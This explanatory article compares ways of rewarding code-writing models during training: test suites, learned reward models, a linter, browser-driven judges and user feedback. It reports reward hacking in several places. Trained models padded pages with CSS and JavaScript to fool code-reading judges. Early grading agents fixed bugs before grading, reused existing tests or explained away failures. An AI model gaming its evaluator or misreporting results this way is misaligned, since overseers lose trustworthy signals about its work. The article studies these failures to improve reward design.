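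A reward model trained on test verdicts can beat the tests themselves. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its graded scores, which distinguish between programs that all fail. But pass-rate rewards are graded too, and they brought no reliable gain in Li and colleagues' comparison. The reward model may do better because it has learned which failed programs resemble correct ones, although no experiment here isolates that effect. On two other training sets, it led the tests by 0.6 to 2.2 points.

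A reward model can also score problems that have no tests, which makes it possible to train on them, although the reward model was itself trained using tests. Adding synthetic problems to the original 24,000, for a total of 44,000, raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by only about one point, to 39.60.

CodeScaler saves time most clearly when choosing among finished programs, where it did about as well as a method that generates and runs tests, in a tenth of the time. During training, the time saved depends on how slow the tests are, and CodeScaler first needs a test-based run to supply the examples.

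Predicting the quality of a test without running it is harder. Bruches and colleagues trained a model on thousands of examples in Java, Python and Go to predict whether a new test will run, increase coverage and catch more mutants. Its average F1 score was 0.69. That may be good enough to discard the worst tests before running the others, but a reward based on these predictions would be noisy.

### When a code checker beat the tests

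Judging code with a linter takes even less computation. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) used the Python linter Pylint to train two diffusion language models. These models start from a fully masked text and fill it in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Pylint checks for undefined names, unreachable code, unused variables and poor style, and gives a score out of 10, which the researchers divided by 10 to get the reward.

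| Model | Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder | Tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| DiffuCoder | Pylint | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| DiffuCoder | Code can be extracted from the answer | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
| Dream-Coder | Tests | 69.1 | 61.9 | 3.6 |
| Dream-Coder | Pylint | 70.9 | 61.8 | 4.0 |

The 13-point gain on HumanEval is weaker support for static checks than its size suggests, because a reward for producing a readable block of code, whatever it contained, brought 11 points. Pylint also beat the test reward, but that reward provided hardly any signal. It stayed near zero throughout training because the models almost never solved the hard training problems.

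Another of their experiments supports this reading. When the researchers revealed a random quarter of the reference solution during training, the same test reward brought DiffuCoder to 68.1 on HumanEval and 16.3 on LiveCodeBench, both higher than with Pylint alone. The experiments also covered only two diffusion models and short Python problems, and outside HumanEval the gains over tests were below one point.

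Pylint cannot detect the missing sort in `median`, because the faulty function is tidy. It checks some aspects of readability that tests don't, but Ouyang and colleagues scored the trained models only on correctness, so it is unclear whether the models' code became easier to read.

### Judges that use the program

Suppose the task is to build a web page where a visitor types some numbers, clicks a button and sees the median. A judge that reads the source code and looks at a screenshot would find a text box, a button and a function with the right name. But someone has to type the numbers and click the button to discover that the page gives 1 for [5, 1, 3], when the median is 3.

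The Qwen team built both kinds of judge for *The Verification Horizon*. The first scored code and screenshots against a checklist. It ranked eight models much as people did (rank correlation 0.81 to 0.91), but on individual pairs of pages it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. This is a serious weakness for training, which depends on comparing attempts at the same task.

Models trained with these judges also learned to write longer and longer CSS and JavaScript, the code that controls a page's appearance and behaviour. A judge that only reads the code can mistake extra code for extra features, so it may give points for an animation that never starts or a menu that never opens.

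The second judge uses the page in a browser:

1. A model reads the task and a description of the page, and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking, scrolling and filling in a form.
2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records the screen and any changes.
3. Another model scores frames from the recording, together with the code, against the checklist.

Planning all the actions at once takes less compute than letting an agent decide after every click, and it avoids errors that build up from step to step. But the judge cannot change its plan if a click reveals something unexpected.

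Models trained with the browser judge scored higher on test tasks than those trained with judges that only looked, and the models' code did not keep growing. The team also used the browser judge to choose the best of four attempts for fine-tuning, and this raised an intermediate model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84. That result matters more than the training curves because people gave the scores. But the judge still reads the source code, so a model could conceivably learn to influence that part of the score.

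For whole projects written from scratch, the team had an agent turn the specification into a checklist, run the code and write its own tests. Early versions often read the code without running it. Some repaired bugs before grading, ran the project's own tests instead of writing new ones, or gave reasons to discount failures. The agent picked the best of up to four projects on 57.9% of tasks at first, and on 67.4% after successive changes to its instructions. A still longer list of rules lowered this to 59.6%.

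This experiment defined the correct choice as the project that passed the most unit tests. The result therefore shows that the agent can approximate a test suite where none exists, but not whether it detects the qualities that tests miss.

### Users as judges

The person who asked for the code knows best whether it is what they wanted. The Qwen team collected 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at its company worked with a coding assistant, and had a model label the engineers' replies. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive. People who are satisfied usually move on to the next request. Of the negative replies, 56.6% were about faulty execution and 21.1% were about misunderstood requests.

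The team then trained a model to make the responses that users had welcomed more likely and those they had rejected less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the model. It scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% after plain fine-tuning on the same sessions, and 28.1% on an internal set of software tasks, compared with 14.8%. Simply leaving out the rejected responses made the results worse, apparently because even a failed attempt contains a lot of useful work.

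These benchmarks use tests, so they show that user feedback can make code more correct. They don't measure whether it also makes code more readable or a better fit with a project, which is where users could help the most.

### Cost, coverage and resistance to exploitation

*The Verification Horizon* compares judges by how easily they can produce rewards, how much of the user's intention they capture and how reliable they remain when a model is trained to maximize their scores. The table applies roughly the same criteria to the judges above.

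| Judge | Cost | What it can assess | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | one sandbox run per program | results on chosen inputs | gaps that stay open all through training |
| Trained test writer | extra model calls and runs | results on more inputs | unfamiliar kinds of error |
| CodeScaler | one pass through a model | what its training tests measured | plausible code that is wrong |
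| Pylint | very low | style and simple defects | tidy code that does the wrong thing |
| Browser judge | a browser session and model calls | behaviour, appearance and layout | features that its planned actions miss |
| Users | no extra runs, but needs real use | anything they notice | few clear signals, slow to collect |

Skipping the tests saves little time when programs are short. In the experiments by Ouyang and colleagues, it cut the time per rollout from 29.3 to 26.5 seconds. For agents, the rollout can take most of the compute. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes a judge that predicts an agent's final reward partway through a task. After the same number of updates, a model trained with this judge scored 3.5 points higher on validation tasks than one trained on complete rollouts, and used 52.7% fewer tokens. Its lead on the test tasks was 1.9 points.

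The options can also be combined. Masud and colleagues cite a method that rewards good reasoning only when the resulting program passes its tests. A judge of readability could likewise rank only the programs that pass. A model could still learn to exploit the judge's preferences, but this would not make up for broken code. For a library function with a clear specification, strong tests followed by such a ranking seem the best choice. Tests are much less useful for a web page, so running a browser session is easier to justify there.

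### Does the judge have to keep changing?

The Qwen team concludes more generally from its experiments that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so the judge has to develop along with the model. A model learns nothing more from tasks it always passes, but harder tasks with the same kind of tests would solve that problem without a new kind of judge.

The stronger reason to update a judge during training is that models learn to exploit it. The judges that read code worked until models learned to pad their pages. The team kept updating its behaviour monitor, but compared it only with having no monitor, so one that was never updated might have done nearly as well. The project-grading agent stayed the same while the model it judged changed, and the paper leaves updating it to future work.

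*Code-A1* comes closer to a direct comparison. Its researchers took tests from several testers and used them as a fixed reward for the 1.5-billion-parameter coder:

| Source of the tests | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained tester, fixed tests | 55.40 |
| The dataset's own tests | 56.23 |
| Fully trained tester, fixed tests | 56.75 |
| Tester that keeps learning during training | 56.95 |

Training the tester added 1.35 points, and letting it keep adapting to the coder added only 0.2 more, so most of the benefit came from having better tests. The run lasted only 111 updates on short functions, and a larger model with more time to find weaknesses could give a different result.

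The evidence supports replacing a judge once a model passes nearly everything or has learned to exploit it, but does not yet establish that every judge needs continuous training alongside the model. Changing the judge also makes rewards harder to interpret, because a rising reward may reflect a more lenient judge rather than better code. To distinguish the two, a developer needs some fixed measure outside the training loop, such as the human evaluation of web pages.
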